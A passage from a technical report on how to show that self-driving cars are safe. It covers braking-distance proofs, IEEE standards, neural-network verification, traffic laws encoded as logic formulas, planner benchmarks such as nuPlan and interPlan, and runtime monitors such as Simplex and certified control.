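Most of their paper is about the numbers that go into the formula. The rear car's braking depends on tyre wear, overheated or wet brakes, the slope, and whether the car is in a bend, because grip that turns the car isn't available to slow it. The lead car's owner may have fitted better brakes. Even two cars on the same stretch of road may differ, if one runs in cleared wheel tracks and the other has its tyres on the ice beside them. Some events break the assumptions outright, such as a boulder that lands on the lead car and stops it dead. (The authors' list also includes a spill of slime eels.)

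To show how much this matters, they computed the minimum gap between two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under various braking limits. Some of their results are below, in metres. Each figure is the worst case for its range, and one g is 9.8 m/s².

| Lead car's hardest braking | Rear car brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | 0.3–0.4 g | 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 g | 663.5 | 68.2 | 8.8 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 100.1 | 40.5 |
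| Over 1 g | 727.2 | 131.9 | 72.4 |

One response is to choose conservative values and accept a longer gap. Koopman and colleagues agree that this may reduce the risk of a crash, but object that the car would be timid and annoying. The table supports their objection for ice, since nobody will tolerate a car that leaves 700 metres in summer in case the road is icy. Their objection is much weaker for ordinary variation in brakes and tyres, because a robotaxi company could choose to accept a few dozen extra metres.

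Their own solution is to divide the ODD into many small ones, each with its own braking limits and its own proof. The car switches between them as conditions change, and it can switch early, for example before a bridge on a near-freezing day. Each proof then needs no probabilities. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right small ODD. If it mistakes a wet road for a dry one, it will rely on a proof that is valid for dry roads but doesn't cover the road it is on.

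### A standard for assumptions

Engineers have since tried to agree on what a car may assume. IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. It covers common situations, such as following another vehicle or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, and lists the quantities for which a developer must set a limit in each. For following, these include the hardest braking of the road user ahead, which is B in the RSS formula. For crossings, they include how fast a pedestrian moves and how quickly she changes direction.

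It leaves out the values. A presentation by IEEE (2022) gives the limits as symbols, and its survey of research on pedestrians shows why numbers would be contentious. People on a crossing without signals averaged 1.5 m/s, the fastest jaywalker in one study reached 4.6 m/s, and another source gives 12.4 m/s for a runner, about as fast as any human has ever run. Regulators had settled little by then. The presentation mentions a German rule that lets a car assume the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s², and a UN rule on lane-keeping systems that classes any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

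Developers have some help in choosing these values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits for four situations from recordings of real traffic, and in April 2025 IEEE added IEEE 3321, a guide to choosing and validating values. An amendment covering more situations and road users followed in May 2026, according to a status report from IEEE (2026). Companies that have to meet the standard, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora, also have votes in the working group that writes it.

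The limits need to cover only "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the presentation defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". That is sensible, but it excludes much of Koopman's heavy tail, if there is one, because nobody can measure the rate of something that happens once in 100 billion miles. IEEE says on its page for the working group that perception and prediction errors are outside the standard's scope, and that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

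### Taking perception as given

RSS has the same limit, because its formulas use the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, which come from the perception system. If that system misses the lorry with the photograph on its back, the car never begins the proper response.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues dealt with such errors separately, by statistics. Their target was at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. Checking that directly would take over a billion hours of recordings, so they proposed three sensing systems, built independently on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Suppose each system misses a danger with probability p per hour, and two systems fail together at most c times as often as they would by pure coincidence. The vote then misses a danger only if at least two systems do, so

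P(miss) ≤ 3·c·p²

If p is one in 100,000 and c is 1, this comes to three misses in ten billion hours, and engineers need only about 100,000 hours of data to check each system.

The result depends heavily on c. If just 1% of each system's misses share a cause with another system's, the vote fails between 100 and 300 times as often as the target allows. The paper gives reasons to expect little overlap. Radar works in bad weather, which hampers cameras, and stray metal confuses radar but not cameras. The vote should work well for the photograph on the lorry, because lidar and radar would both detect something solid. But all three systems might miss the dog's thin cable leash in Koopman's story. A car that relies on cameras alone can't use this argument, at least in the form the paper gives it.

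The proof about braking depends on a statistical claim about sensing. That claim depends on an assumption about how often different sensors fail together, which can only be checked with data.

### Collision avoidance in aircraft

Aviation shows how much written rules and proofs can achieve when the inputs are more predictable. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a large rule-based safeguard that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) describes its logic as the work of many years, with heuristic rules whose justification has been lost. Even so, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2024 that the risk of a midair collision had fallen by 90%, thanks in part to TCAS, according to The Air Current. Other things improved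 over the same decades, so the rules don't explain the whole drop, but it is good evidence that people can write effective safety rules without a complete theory behind them.

The hand-written rules in TCAS were hard to change, for example to suit new surveillance equipment. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces them with tables that a computer has optimised. Engineers specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is, rating a collision as far worse than a needless alert. The computer then works backwards from possible collisions to find the best advice for each situation. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* explains that the system also allows for imperfect sensors by assigning probabilities to a range of possible positions and speeds for another aircraft.

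Getting the new system into aircraft is slower. After a fatal collision near Washington in January 2025, the US accident investigator, the NTSB, recommended requiring it on new and existing airliners. The FAA has agreed to update its standards, but The Air Current reports no commitment to require the equipment.

### Proving things about a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, gave researchers a good chance to prove properties of a learned component. Its tables take up a lot of memory, so engineers trained small neural networks to imitate them. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It outputs a score for each possible piece of advice, such as "turn left" or "clear of conflict".

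Engineers can state what they want from such a network in terms of its inputs. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead, close, and flying towards the drone, the advice must not be "clear of conflict". Each of those conditions is a range for one of the network's five input numbers. To prove the property, a solver searches for five numbers within those ranges that produce the forbidden advice. If it finds some, the engineers have a concrete failure to study. If it proves there are none, the property holds for every possible input in the ranges, including those nobody has tested.

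The search is hard because of the network's ReLUs, units that pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. The solver may have to consider both cases for each ReLU, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 of them, which makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that avoids most of this work. It starts with the linear arithmetic, lets some ReLUs have inputs and outputs that don't match, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when repairs aren't enough. The method handled networks ten times as large as earlier methods could. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes it as sound and complete, meaning that it never proves a false property and, given enough time, always reaches an answer.

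ACAS Xu takes five numbers as input, while a colour image from a modest 640 × 480 camera contains 921,600. The larger problem is defining what to prove. In ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is close" is a range of one input. For a self-driving car, the equivalent property would be "if a pedestrian is present, the network reports a pedestrian", but no range of pixel values corresponds to a pedestrian being present. A pedestrian may be near or far, in a raincoat or behind a pram, and any single pixel could have any value. Anyone who could write down exactly which images contain a pedestrian would already have a perfect pedestrian detector and wouldn't need the network. Unlike pedestrians, aircraft also have transponders, which reply when another aircraft's equipment requests their location.

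Most existing proofs show only that the network's answer for one correctly classified image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, explain why this is of little use on the road. Nightfall changes nearly every pixel by a lot. A set of images wide enough to include the same scene at night also includes a vast number that no camera could ever take, so we can't infer anything about driving at night from a result about the whole set. They think the solvers are good enough and the obstacle is describing the disturbance.

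They proposed a neater description. In a driving simulator, they took two pictures from exactly the same spot, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The question now has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixels. To answer it, they used bound propagation, which pushes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. If a ReLU receives 2p − q, where p lies between 1 and 2 and q between 0 and 1, its output must lie between 1 and 4. The final range may be wider than the true range, so the method can fail to verify that a safe network is safe, but it won't verify a dangerous one as safe.

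The networks the researchers checked only steered, at a constant 20 mph. The simulated car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane, and the researchers calculated that it could tolerate a sustained steering error of about 0.84 degrees. The method found conditions in which the networks trained only in clear weather failed, without anyone driving in those conditions. It also found a network that looked acceptable at the conditions the researchers had captured but had its worst error at a strength between them, which an ordinary test would have missed. The researchers call their evidence of such hidden failures preliminary.

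This is real progress, since the largest of these networks had 101,888 ReLUs, against 300 in ACAS Xu, and the calculation took minutes. But the property concerns steering within a lane, which the researchers could define by measuring distances, and they still proved nothing about pedestrians. An equal blend of a day picture and a night picture also may not look like dusk. The team first tried a standard formula for fog, whose pictures matched the simulator's fairly well, but dropped it because the network reacted far more strongly to them than to the simulator's. They left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that two fixed pictures can't represent.

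Another line of work estimates a limit on perception errors instead of describing images. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) measures the network's errors in situations where the right answer is known, such as the true distance to a wall. From these it derives a limit that new errors will stay within, say, 95% of the time, with separate limits for situations where the network is more or less accurate. A program then computes everywhere the vehicle could end up if errors stay within these limits, and checks that none of those outcomes is a crash. The examples are a toy problem, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and a one-tenth-scale racing car.

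This connects perception to a proof about the whole vehicle, which RSS doesn't do, but it adds the assumption that errors on the road will resemble the recorded ones. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) warn that guarantees that assume fixed error limits or known distributions stop being valid in varied surroundings. They propose validating the model of perception errors as part of the same method. Their test cases were also small, and one used the same car and hill.

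With this kind of statistics, setting a limit that errors exceed only once in a billion cases takes about a billion recorded cases, all from conditions like those the car will meet. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors turned to proofs because they thought nobody could collect that much data.

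## Experiments with written traffic rules and rule-based planners

Traffic law contains many more duties than the handful RSS covers. Several research teams have rewritten parts of the law as formulas that a computer can check against recorded driving. Others have compared rule-based planners with learned ones in simulators.

### An overtaking rule as a formula

German law allows drivers to overtake only on the left. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates this rule and several others for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, which adds expressions about time to ordinary logic. It leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, road signs and poor visibility. Three of the time expressions appear below: □ means "always", ○ means "at the next moment" and U means "until".

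The translation takes three steps:

1. Split the rule into a condition and a duty. This rule has no condition, so it starts as "always, don't overtake on the right".
2. Find the exceptions and add their opposites to the condition. German law lets traffic on the right go faster when traffic is dense, in acceleration lanes, in lanes that branch off, and in towns (but not on motorways that run through towns).
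3. Replace every phrase with labels that a computer can work out from a map and the positions of vehicles. "Overtaking on the right" becomes a sequence in which the car is behind another vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it.

The result is

□[(¬branching ∧ ¬acceleration ∧ ¬dense ∧ (¬town ∨ motorway)) → ¬(behind ∧ ○(behind U (right U in-front)))]

Small choices in writing the formula change what it forbids. Without the brackets around "¬town ∨ motorway", the ban would apply on every motorway, even in a traffic jam. The formula also omits an exception for deceleration lanes, where drivers may pass slow traffic at a moderate speed. German traffic law never defines overtaking, so Esterle and his co-authors followed a 1968 court decision under which passing a vehicle is enough. An earlier team had defined it as changing lanes, passing and moving back. A driver who stays in the right-hand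 lane and passes somebody breaks the rule only under the court's definition.

The rule about safe distance is much shorter. It applies all the time, so the formula is just □ safe-distance. All the difficulty is in deciding when the label "safe-distance" is true, which the computer does with a braking calculation like the one in RSS.

### Numbers that the law leaves out

Many of the labels need a threshold, and the law seldom provides one. Esterle and colleagues used these:

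| What the law refers to | What the formula checks |
|---|---|
| A "substantially higher" speed when overtaking | At least 10 km/h faster |
| Dense traffic | Eight or more others within 20 m |
| Not speeding up while being overtaken | No acceleration above 0.5 m/s² with a vehicle within 3 m |
| A lane that is about to end | 55 m left at the German site, 20 m at the Chinese one |
| A "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead | A braking calculation with a reaction time of 1 second |

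The 10 km/h figure comes from a court ruling, but that ruling concerned trucks. The threshold for dense traffic looks strict, since on a two-lane carriageway it amounts to about one vehicle for every nine metres of lane, which is a queue. A driver who passes on the right in traffic that is heavy but not queuing would break the formula but perhaps not the law. A car has to use some number, even though choosing one still leaves a word like "dense" open to interpretation.

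The researchers then ran the formulas on recordings of people merging at one site in Germany and one in China, using the German rules for both. German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4%. At both sites, about a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. Where a lane ended, about 1% of vehicles in Germany and just over 2% in China failed to merge in turn.

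These percentages depend on how the formulas were written as well as on how people drove. Esterle and colleagues found far more violations of the safe-distance rule than an earlier study had, and they attributed the difference to the reaction time they had added. They also considered a violation rate near 100% a likely sign of a mistake in the formula, and the recordings helped them find errors in their labels. Still, the lane-change figure leaves developers with a difficult choice, because a car that obeys the formula will reject gaps that people routinely take and may wait a long time at a busy merge, while a car that learns from those people will also learn to cut in too close.

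The exercise exposed a conflict in German traffic law. Traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers have to let others in one at a time. The law doesn't specify that merging in turn is an exception to the right of way. Drivers may not force their way in if nobody lets them merge, and those involved in a crash often share the blame.

Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe similar work by Maierhofer and colleagues, who encoded motorway rules from German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They later added traffic lights and right of way at urban intersections. A program can then check whether a drive satisfies all the encoded rules. Manas, Keser and Knoll say that encoding a whole traffic code is arduous and that researchers often start with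 a subset, such as motorway driving.

### Searching for broken laws

A traffic rule written as a formula can be useful even if it is never installed in a car. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) used Chinese traffic law to test driving software and searched by computer for situations in which the software would fail.

Of the 60 relevant provisions, 57 could be written as formulas. The other three were too vague, including a duty to obey the instructions of ferry staff. This is a good result for written rules, but some of the formulas leave the hard part to other software. The formula for junctions without lights, for example, uses a variable that means "a vehicle with priority is ahead", and a separate program has to work out whether that is true.

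The formulas use signal temporal logic, which can express time limits and also measures how far a car is from breaking a rule. Take the law on yellow lights, which says that vehicles already past the stop line may carry on. The team turned it into two requirements:

- If the light is yellow and the car has reached the line, the car must be moving at some point in the next two time steps.
- If the light is yellow and the car is just short of the line, the car must come to a near standstill at some point in the next three time steps.

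The requirement to stop is questionable. A car doing 50 km/h that is just short of the line when the light changes can't stop in time, so it can satisfy the formula only by stopping in the junction. Some of the violations that such a test finds may therefore come from errors in translating the rule into a formula.

The search begins by listing the different ways to break each law. If a law has the form "if A or B, then C", the car can break it by failing to do C either when A holds or when B holds. The laws that the team could test had 82 such ways in total. The computer then runs random scenarios and scores how close each one came to a violation. With a limit of 80 km/h, a run that peaks at 78 scores −2, and one that peaks at 85 scores +5, where a positive score is a violation. The computer keeps the runs that came closest, alters the positions, speeds, weather and types of vehicle, and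 tries again.

Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, against the 24 provisions that their simulator could handle. (It had no railway tracks or traffic lights with arrows, for instance.) Apollo broke 14 of them, and 173 test cases ended in a crash. In one, it waited so long at a yellow light that it crossed on red. In another, it miscalculated its distance from a bus it was overtaking.

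Apollo 5.0, which was entirely hand-programmed, broke 12 traffic laws and crashed 77 times. Apollo 6.0, which used a deep-learning model, broke 14 and crashed 96 times. Sun and colleagues attribute version 6.0's more aggressive driving to the model. That is plausible, but a comparison of two versions is weak evidence about learning in general. The results also don't show that hand-written code is reliable, since version 5.0 broke half of the laws in the test.

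The search itself helped only a little. It found 25 of the 82 ways on average in its best scenario, while random scenarios found about 20.

### Ranking the rules

When two traffic laws conflict, a list of formulas can only show that the car will break at least one of them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a way to choose which one to break. They developed it for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

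In a rulebook, every rule is a function that assigns a number to each possible course of events. Zero means the car obeyed the rule, and higher numbers mean worse violations. For a speed limit, the number could be the time the car spent above it. For harm to people, the paper suggests the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. The method never excludes an option, because all the options may be bad and the car still has to pick one.

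Engineers then rank the rules by importance. They don't have to rank every pair. An outcome x is at least as good as an outcome y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

So x may break some rules more than y does, provided that it breaks a more important rule less.

Suppose a car has stalled in the lane ahead, and there is a solid line to the left. The paper works through an example with the same structure, which has four paths and four rules:

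| Path | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the stalled car? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Short |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Long |
| Cross the line in a wider arc | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

If "don't get blocked" ranks highest and "keep the path short" ranks lowest, stopping is the worst option and the wider arc is worse than the narrower one. The car squeezes past if engineers rank the solid-line rule above the clearance rule, and crosses the line if they rank clearance higher. Until they rank those two rules against each other, the rulebook permits either. A real rulebook would also need a rule against collisions at the top, so that the car wouldn't cross in front of an oncoming van.

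When rules are strictly ranked and scores measure the size of each violation, even the smallest violation of a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. Suppose a car must leave one metre of clearance but can leave only 99 centimetres if it stays in its lane. If the clearance rule ranks above the rule against crossing the centre line, the car has to drive into the oncoming lane to gain one centimetre. Engineers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and adding their weighted scores, but then they have to decide how many seconds across the line are equivalent to a centimetre of clearance.

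Adding a rule anywhere but the very bottom of the priority order may also overturn some existing strict preferences. Censi and colleagues prove that a rule added at the bottom leaves them all intact. But an engineer who discovers a missing rule about something dangerous will probably want it near the top, where it can create new conflicts with rules that worked before.

Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, doubt that one ranking can suit every situation. They plan to use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to find conflicts in the British Highway Code before a car encounters them. Their example is a red light with a green arrow for turning, where one rule forbids what another allows. They also point out that a car without a plan for a broken light or a sign covered in graffiti might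 wait there forever.

### Rules against learning in nuPlan

Researchers can use a rulebook to compare paths, but they still have to test how well a car drives when it follows the rules. The usual test for planners is nuPlan, which Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024).

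Every test starts from a recorded moment. In an open-loop test, the recording continues regardless of what the planner does, and the score depends on how closely the planner's path matches the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the car, and the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for staying in the middle of the lane and adjusting speed to the gap ahead.

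The closed-loop score for one scenario is a product of penalties times a weighted average. Leaving the drivable area or making too little progress multiplies the score by zero, while causing a collision or driving against the traffic multiplies it by a half or zero. The average gives a weight of 5 to time-to-collision (how soon the car would hit something if nothing changed), 5 to progress, 4 to the speed limit and 2 to comfort. A car with full marks for time-to-collision and speed, 0.8 for progress and 0.5 for comfort gets

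(5 × 1 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 16 = 0.875

and if it also drives onto the pavement, it gets nothing.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| IDM (rules) | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Raster (learned) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| UrbanDriver (learned) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

UrbanDriver predicted what a person would do far better than a rule for following the car in front, but it drove worse. When a learned planner makes a small mistake, it ends up in a situation slightly different from its training data, where it makes a bigger one. A version of UrbanDriver trained only in Las Vegas scored 0.57 there and 0.18 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left.

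The planner that won the first nuPlan competition was mostly rule-based, with a learned model adjusting the later part of its path. Its rule-based part, PDM-Closed, generates 15 candidate paths, simulates them and picks the best. It scores about 92 out of 100 on ordinary scenarios.

Two features of the nuPlan test probably inflate PDM-Closed's score. Karnchanachari and colleagues concede that IDM traffic may give an unfair advantage to a planner that makes the same assumptions, and PDM-Closed uses IDM to generate its paths. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) also explain in *RAD-LAD* that PDM-Closed picks its path with a formula that matches nuPlan's scoring.

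### Rare situations

PDM-Closed can't change lanes, yet it scored 92 on nuPlan. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) took this as a sign that nuPlan was too easy. They first searched its recordings for hard cases and found 51 in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. But 20 of these were caused by simulation faults, such as a car starting off the road, and in eight more the other vehicles behaved absurdly, such as by running a red light.

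The interPlan test adds obstacles, people and new destinations to nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten for each of eight types: construction sites, accident sites, jaywalkers, parked cars to edge around, parked cars to overtake through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero.

PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42, which was still the highest. Plain IDM scored 31, and the best learned planners, none of which had trained on scenes like these, scored 25.

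Even PDM-Closed's average of 42 overstates how well it drove. It scored 62 in each of the three lane-change categories without ever reaching the correct lane, because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong one. Those categories supply more than half of its points. Without them, PDM-Closed averages 30, the best learned planner 23 and IDM 13. PDM-Closed still leads, but the results no longer show that simple rules in general outperform learned planners.

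PDM-Closed scored zero at accident sites, where it stopped behind the wrecks and waited for them to move. It did worse than IDM with jaywalkers because it evaluates its paths only two seconds ahead. In two scenarios, by the time a pedestrian came within that range, it was too late to avoid them. The learned planners also had problems. One of them, PDM-Open, got past a parked car only because it had failed to follow a bend.

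Hallgarten and colleagues also had a language model choose a manoeuvre once a second, such as "merge left" or "stop and wait", while PDM-Closed planned the path. With the small model Llama-7B, this raised the score to 53. Language models that planned the path alone scored at most 22. All of these models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current one would perform.

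### More realistic traffic

In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with a learned model that imitates how people drive. Its vehicles edge round each other, cut in and sometimes give way. They tested planners on a random set of nuPlan scenarios and on a hard set:

| Planner | Random set, IDM traffic | Random set, learned traffic | Hard set, IDM traffic | Hard set, learned traffic |
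|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 91.6 | 90.6 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Recorded human drive | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Closed's score fell by only a point on the random set, where it remained higher than those of the learned planners. On the hard set, its score fell by eight points, to below those of both learned planners in the table.

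The last row is the best evidence that the old traffic was unrealistic. Real people's driving scored 76 among IDM vehicles, well below PDM-Closed, presumably because those vehicles didn't make room as the real ones had. Peng and colleagues describe their benchmark as fairer, and it probably is, but its new traffic may not be neutral either. Only the vehicles that interact most with the test car respond to it, and the others repeat the recording, which suits a planner that has learned to drive like the people in the recordings.

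### A better set of rules

By March 2026, Ghosh and colleagues had a different explanation for why rules did poorly in rare situations. They thought PDM-Closed lacked some basic abilities. Their planner, RAD, recalculates its possible routes at every step, while PDM-Closed calculates them only once, at the start. RAD considers neighbouring lanes, including oncoming ones, and favours paths that end closer to its destination. When something blocks the way, it reduces the penalties for driving against the traffic or outside the drivable area. A rulebook with weights would handle the stalled car in a similar way.

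They also built LAD, a learned planner based on a small language model, and a hybrid that adds LAD's path to RAD's candidates and uses the rules to choose among them.

| Planner | Ordinary scenarios | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 42 |
| RAD (rules) | 92 | 72 |
| LAD (learned) | 78 | 40 |
| RAD-LAD (hybrid) | 92 | 74 |

RAD's score of 72 is a big improvement, and it came from fairly simple additions. In a separate trial on other interPlan scenes, the preference for getting closer to the destination added six points, and relaxing the rules when blocked added nearly three. The hybrid's further gain of two points is too small to mean much, since on a test with 80 scenarios it is equivalent to perfect scores on fewer than two extra scenarios.

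RAD uses rules written by people to choose between candidate paths, but some of those paths come from recordings of human driving, so it is not purely rule-based.

These results weaken the claim that rare situations defeat written rules. Many of the hard cases needed only a lane change. But RAD appeared two years after interPlan, which specifically tests getting round blockages and changing lanes. Its success is good evidence that engineers can write rules for a type of difficulty they have already seen. Testing whether they can anticipate one would require types of scene that had not been published when RAD was designed. The RAD paper responds that the planner also does well on ordinary driving, which shows that the new rules did no harm there but not how they would cope with something new. RAD also earned its score among vehicles that follow versions of IDM, so it may lose points in traffic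 that behaves more like human drivers, as PDM-Closed did.

None of these scores is a crash rate. All of nuPlan's recordings cover about 25,000 miles, assuming an average speed of 20 mph, while the car in Koopman's example meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles.

### Planners that always know where everything is

The planners in nuPlan, interPlan, nuPlan-R and RAD-LAD receive a map and a list of objects with their positions, instead of camera or lidar data. In nuPlan, a powerful program prepared that list after the drive and could use later sensor readings, which a car on the road doesn't have yet, to work out what an earlier one had shown. The nuPlan dataset leaves out night-time and heavy rain because they would have made the list less accurate. LawBreaker also gave Apollo the true positions of objects, since Apollo's perception software was still under development.

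These tests are good at separating planning errors from perception errors. When PDM-Closed waits behind a wreck or Apollo runs a red light, faulty sensing can't be the cause. The tests can reveal missing rules and conflicts between rules, but not conditions the system fails to recognise.

Karnchanachari and colleagues added realistic errors to the positions and headings of nearby objects, and UrbanDriver's score dropped only from 0.67 to 0.64. But the planner still received every object, just slightly out of place. In the case of the lorry with a photograph of an empty road on its back, the same test would still have given the planner a large stationary object about 60 metres ahead.

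## Experiments with runtime monitors

If perception misses the lorry, no rule in the planner will help, so another component in the car has to catch the mistake. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system while it drives and intervenes or raises an alarm. Koopman's "checker" is one example.

### The Simplex design

The classic pattern for such monitors is Simplex, which combines a complex controller, a simple one and a switch between them. The complex controller performs well but may contain neural networks or other software that nobody can fully verify. The simple controller can do little more than keep the system safe, but engineers design it conservatively enough to trust it.

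The system has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a crash. Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 12 m/s and the simple controller can brake at 6 m/s². The car needs 12 metres to stop, so switching at 11 metres is too late, even though the car is still undamaged. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can always avoid disaster, and the system switches at the edge of that region.

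*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight controller is highly optimised, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

In the usual version of Simplex, both controllers rely on the same software to interpret the sensors. That is a serious weakness in a car, where interpreting sensor data is harder and more error-prone than steering or braking.

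### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

The obvious repair is to give the monitor some simpler perception of its own. Jackson and colleagues liked this idea at first and then gave it up, because they wanted a monitor to have three properties:

- Verifiable: it is small enough for engineers to prove correct or test exhaustively.
- Tolerant: it steps in only when the car's proposed action is dangerous.
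- Sensitive: it prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions, and doesn't merely soften them.

It is easy to build a verifiable monitor that is either sensitive or tolerant. One that never lets the car move is sensitive, and one that never steps in is tolerant. To be both, a monitor has to tell harmless things from dangerous ones, which takes sophisticated perception that nobody can verify.

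Falling snow shows the difficulty, because lidar pulses bounce off snowflakes close to the car. If the monitor brakes whenever a few points are close, snow will stop the car on an empty road. If it brakes only when most points are close, it may fail to brake for a motorcycle. The monitor could run an algorithm that filters out snow, but engineers would then have to verify that algorithm.

Existing safeguards fit the pattern. Automatic emergency braking often acts too late to prevent a crash, so it isn't sensitive enough. A monitor that enforces RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only if it relies on the car's full perception system. This argument is based on experience, so it doesn't rule out a simple form of perception that works well enough in limited conditions.

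### Making the main system supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose a solution based on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The main system must give the monitor a certificate containing its proposed action and sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which ones to submit but can't invent any.

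To carry on along a lane, for example, the main system submits a selection of lidar points. Each point is evidence that nothing blocks the straight line between the sensor and the place where the pulse bounced back. The monitor makes three checks:

1. Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
2. The points extend to all four edges of the space the car will drive through.
3. No gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set size.

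If all three conditions hold, nothing wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be standing within the stopping distance. The main system can use any algorithm to remove snowflakes. If it also removes a real obstacle, it leaves too large a gap in the lidar points, and the monitor rejects the certificate. The monitor would also reject a certificate that missed the lorry with the photograph on its back, because the main system couldn't supply lidar points from behind it.

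The researchers proved this monitor correct and tried it on a one-tenth-scale car. The monitor let the car continue through falling confetti, which stood in for snow. When they altered the main software to wrongly discard plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor stopped the car. They don't report how many trials they ran, and the test version left out the cryptographic signatures.

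The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that produced the certificates. This comparison slightly overstates how much simpler the monitor is, because all but 98 of the 2,162 lines belong to general-purpose libraries. But the perception software in a real car is far larger than either.

The certificate also has gaps. It can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. A very thin object can fit between the points, so the certificate would probably miss the dog's leash in Koopman's story. It covers only what is in the lane now, not a pedestrian about to step into it. If a bug prevents the main system from assembling good evidence, the monitor will stop the car even when it is in no danger.

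A similar check on lane markings worked less well. The team ran it on recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance program, and it caught several cases where the program had put the lane lines in the wrong place. But it also rejected correct lines when the markings were faded or hidden behind queuing cars. The researchers point out that lane lines are a social convention, which no sensor can measure directly.

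### Detecting obstacles without naming them

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) took the approach that Jackson's team had abandoned. It kept the monitor's own perception simple by leaving out classification, because a car needs to know where an object is to avoid it, but not what kind of object it is.

Their monitor uses an older lidar algorithm that separates the ground from whatever rises steeply out of it. Because the algorithm is plain geometry, the researchers could work out how tall an object has to be for the lidar to pick it up at each distance. The monitor compares its obstacles with those from the neural network in Baidu's Apollo software, and brakes if the network has missed something in the car's way. It also caps the car's speed at

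v = √((a·L)² + 2·a·D) − a·L

where a is the car's braking, L is the longest delay before it brakes, and D is the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. With braking of 6 m/s², a delay of half a second and a D of 60 metres, the cap is 24 m/s (86 km/h). If fog halves D, the cap drops to about 16 m/s (58 km/h).

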